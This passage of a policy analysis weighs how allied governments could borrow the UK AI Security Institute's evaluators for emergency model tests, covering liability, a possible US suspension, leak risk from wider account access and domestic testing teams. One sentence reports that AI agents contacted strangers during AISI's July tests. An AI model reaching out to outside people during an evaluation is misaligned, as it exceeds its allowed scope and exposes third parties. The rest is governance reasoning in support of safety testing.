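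**Liability.** The example adds no days for liability because lawyers could negotiate during the wait for Washington. Without that wait, their negotiations could become the longest delay. AI agents contacted strangers during AISI's July tests, so before lending evaluators, AISI would have good reason to insist on agreeing compensation terms and naming someone who can stop a test.

The parties could hold exercises in which they test an open-weight model but still send a practice request to Washington and a developer. They should record how long each step takes. After two or three exercises, they could replace most of the assumptions in the example with measurements, including the five days assumed for the developer, which might turn out to be one or 20. An exercise would also show whether the borrower's staff could run AISI's tools. If they could, the slowest of the four routes would take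 less time.

### If Washington suspends the agreement

A president who was worried about a model could ignore the whole agreement. The licence exception would depend on regulations that the American government can change, and the White House held back British access in the autumn with only a request to two companies. An ally that had relied on the agreement might be worse off, because it might have neglected other preparations.

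No wording can prevent a suspension, but an agreement can make one shorter and easier to challenge. It could require American officials to name an end date, so that the borrower can plan around it, and to provide a summary of their own tests during the suspension. If Washington broke these promises, it would find it harder to borrow British evaluators later, which would matter if its own testing centre were short of people.

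Some of the help can also come before the dispute. AISI could send its allies a short summary of each important model on the day of release, after the developer had checked the summary for secrets. The borrower would then lose nothing if Washington closed AISI's account a week later. For a model that AISI had never tested, such as Mythos 5.1 at its launch, the borrower would have to rely instead on published results and tests of similar open-weight models.

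An unreliable agreement may still be worth signing. Even if Washington suspended it in half of all crises, the borrower could get a remote test in about eight days in the rest. Without an agreement, the borrower would wait 26 days under the same assumptions and miss the deadline every time.

### Wider access and leaks

Every institute with an account is another place from which someone could steal a login, a jailbreak or a transcript. Suppose each institute has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year of continuous access. With ten institutes, the chance of at least one leak is about 9.6%:

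$$1-(1-0.01)^{10}\approx0.096$$

But emergency access need not last all year. If the risk is proportional to time, ten institutes with access for 14 days would have a combined chance of a leak of about 0.4%. The real risk would probably be higher, because people make mistakes when they hurry and thieves would know the model was valuable. The developer could reduce the risk by preparing the accounts in advance and leaving them switched off.

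Most borrowers don't need their own account. If AISI tests the model and shares its conclusion with ten governments, only one more institute gains access to the model. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to giving every ally a login than to sharing findings. An ally that wanted direct access should first meet the same security standard as AISI, including monitoring during tests.

### Spending the effort at home

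A borrower might gain more from training its own evaluators than from negotiating with Britain and the United States for years. Domestic evaluators would know the country's hospitals and language, and no ally could recall them. Japan shows that this is possible. Its AI safety institute published a detailed assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found that the model was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to a Japanese news site's report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

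But the American centre had published its own assessment on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). A Japanese minister who needed an answer that month would have done better to read the American report. The Japanese assessment was still useful as a second opinion and as practice. It's unclear whether the institute was trying to be fast.

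GLM-5.3 was also an open-weight model. In the example, a borrower with excellent evaluators of its own would not have to ask Britain for evaluators or wait for the release of British findings, which would save at most four of the 26 days. It would still wait 17 days for Washington. More testers would help much more with the next Chinese open-weight model than with a closed American one.

Some domestic investment could also improve access. Australia's review of the Medicare break-in recommended encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in the country, partly to increase the government's leverage over them, according to PM&C. A developer with a local laboratory has more to lose by ignoring the government, though it would still have to obey an American order.

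A government with little money could also use private testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's accreditation service certify companies that can evaluate AI for critical infrastructure, which would give the government a list of suppliers to call. They also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, which is another reason for borrowers to have some capacity of their own. AISI could not answer basic questions from a dozen governments in the same week.

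A small domestic team would complement a standing agreement. With two or three people who could read a transcript, question AISI's methods and explain the result to a minister, the borrowing government could make much better use of AISI's findings. The team could also take part in the exercises and gradually learn to run AISI's tools. A full testing institute would take far longer to build and would still need the same permission from Washington to test a closed American model.
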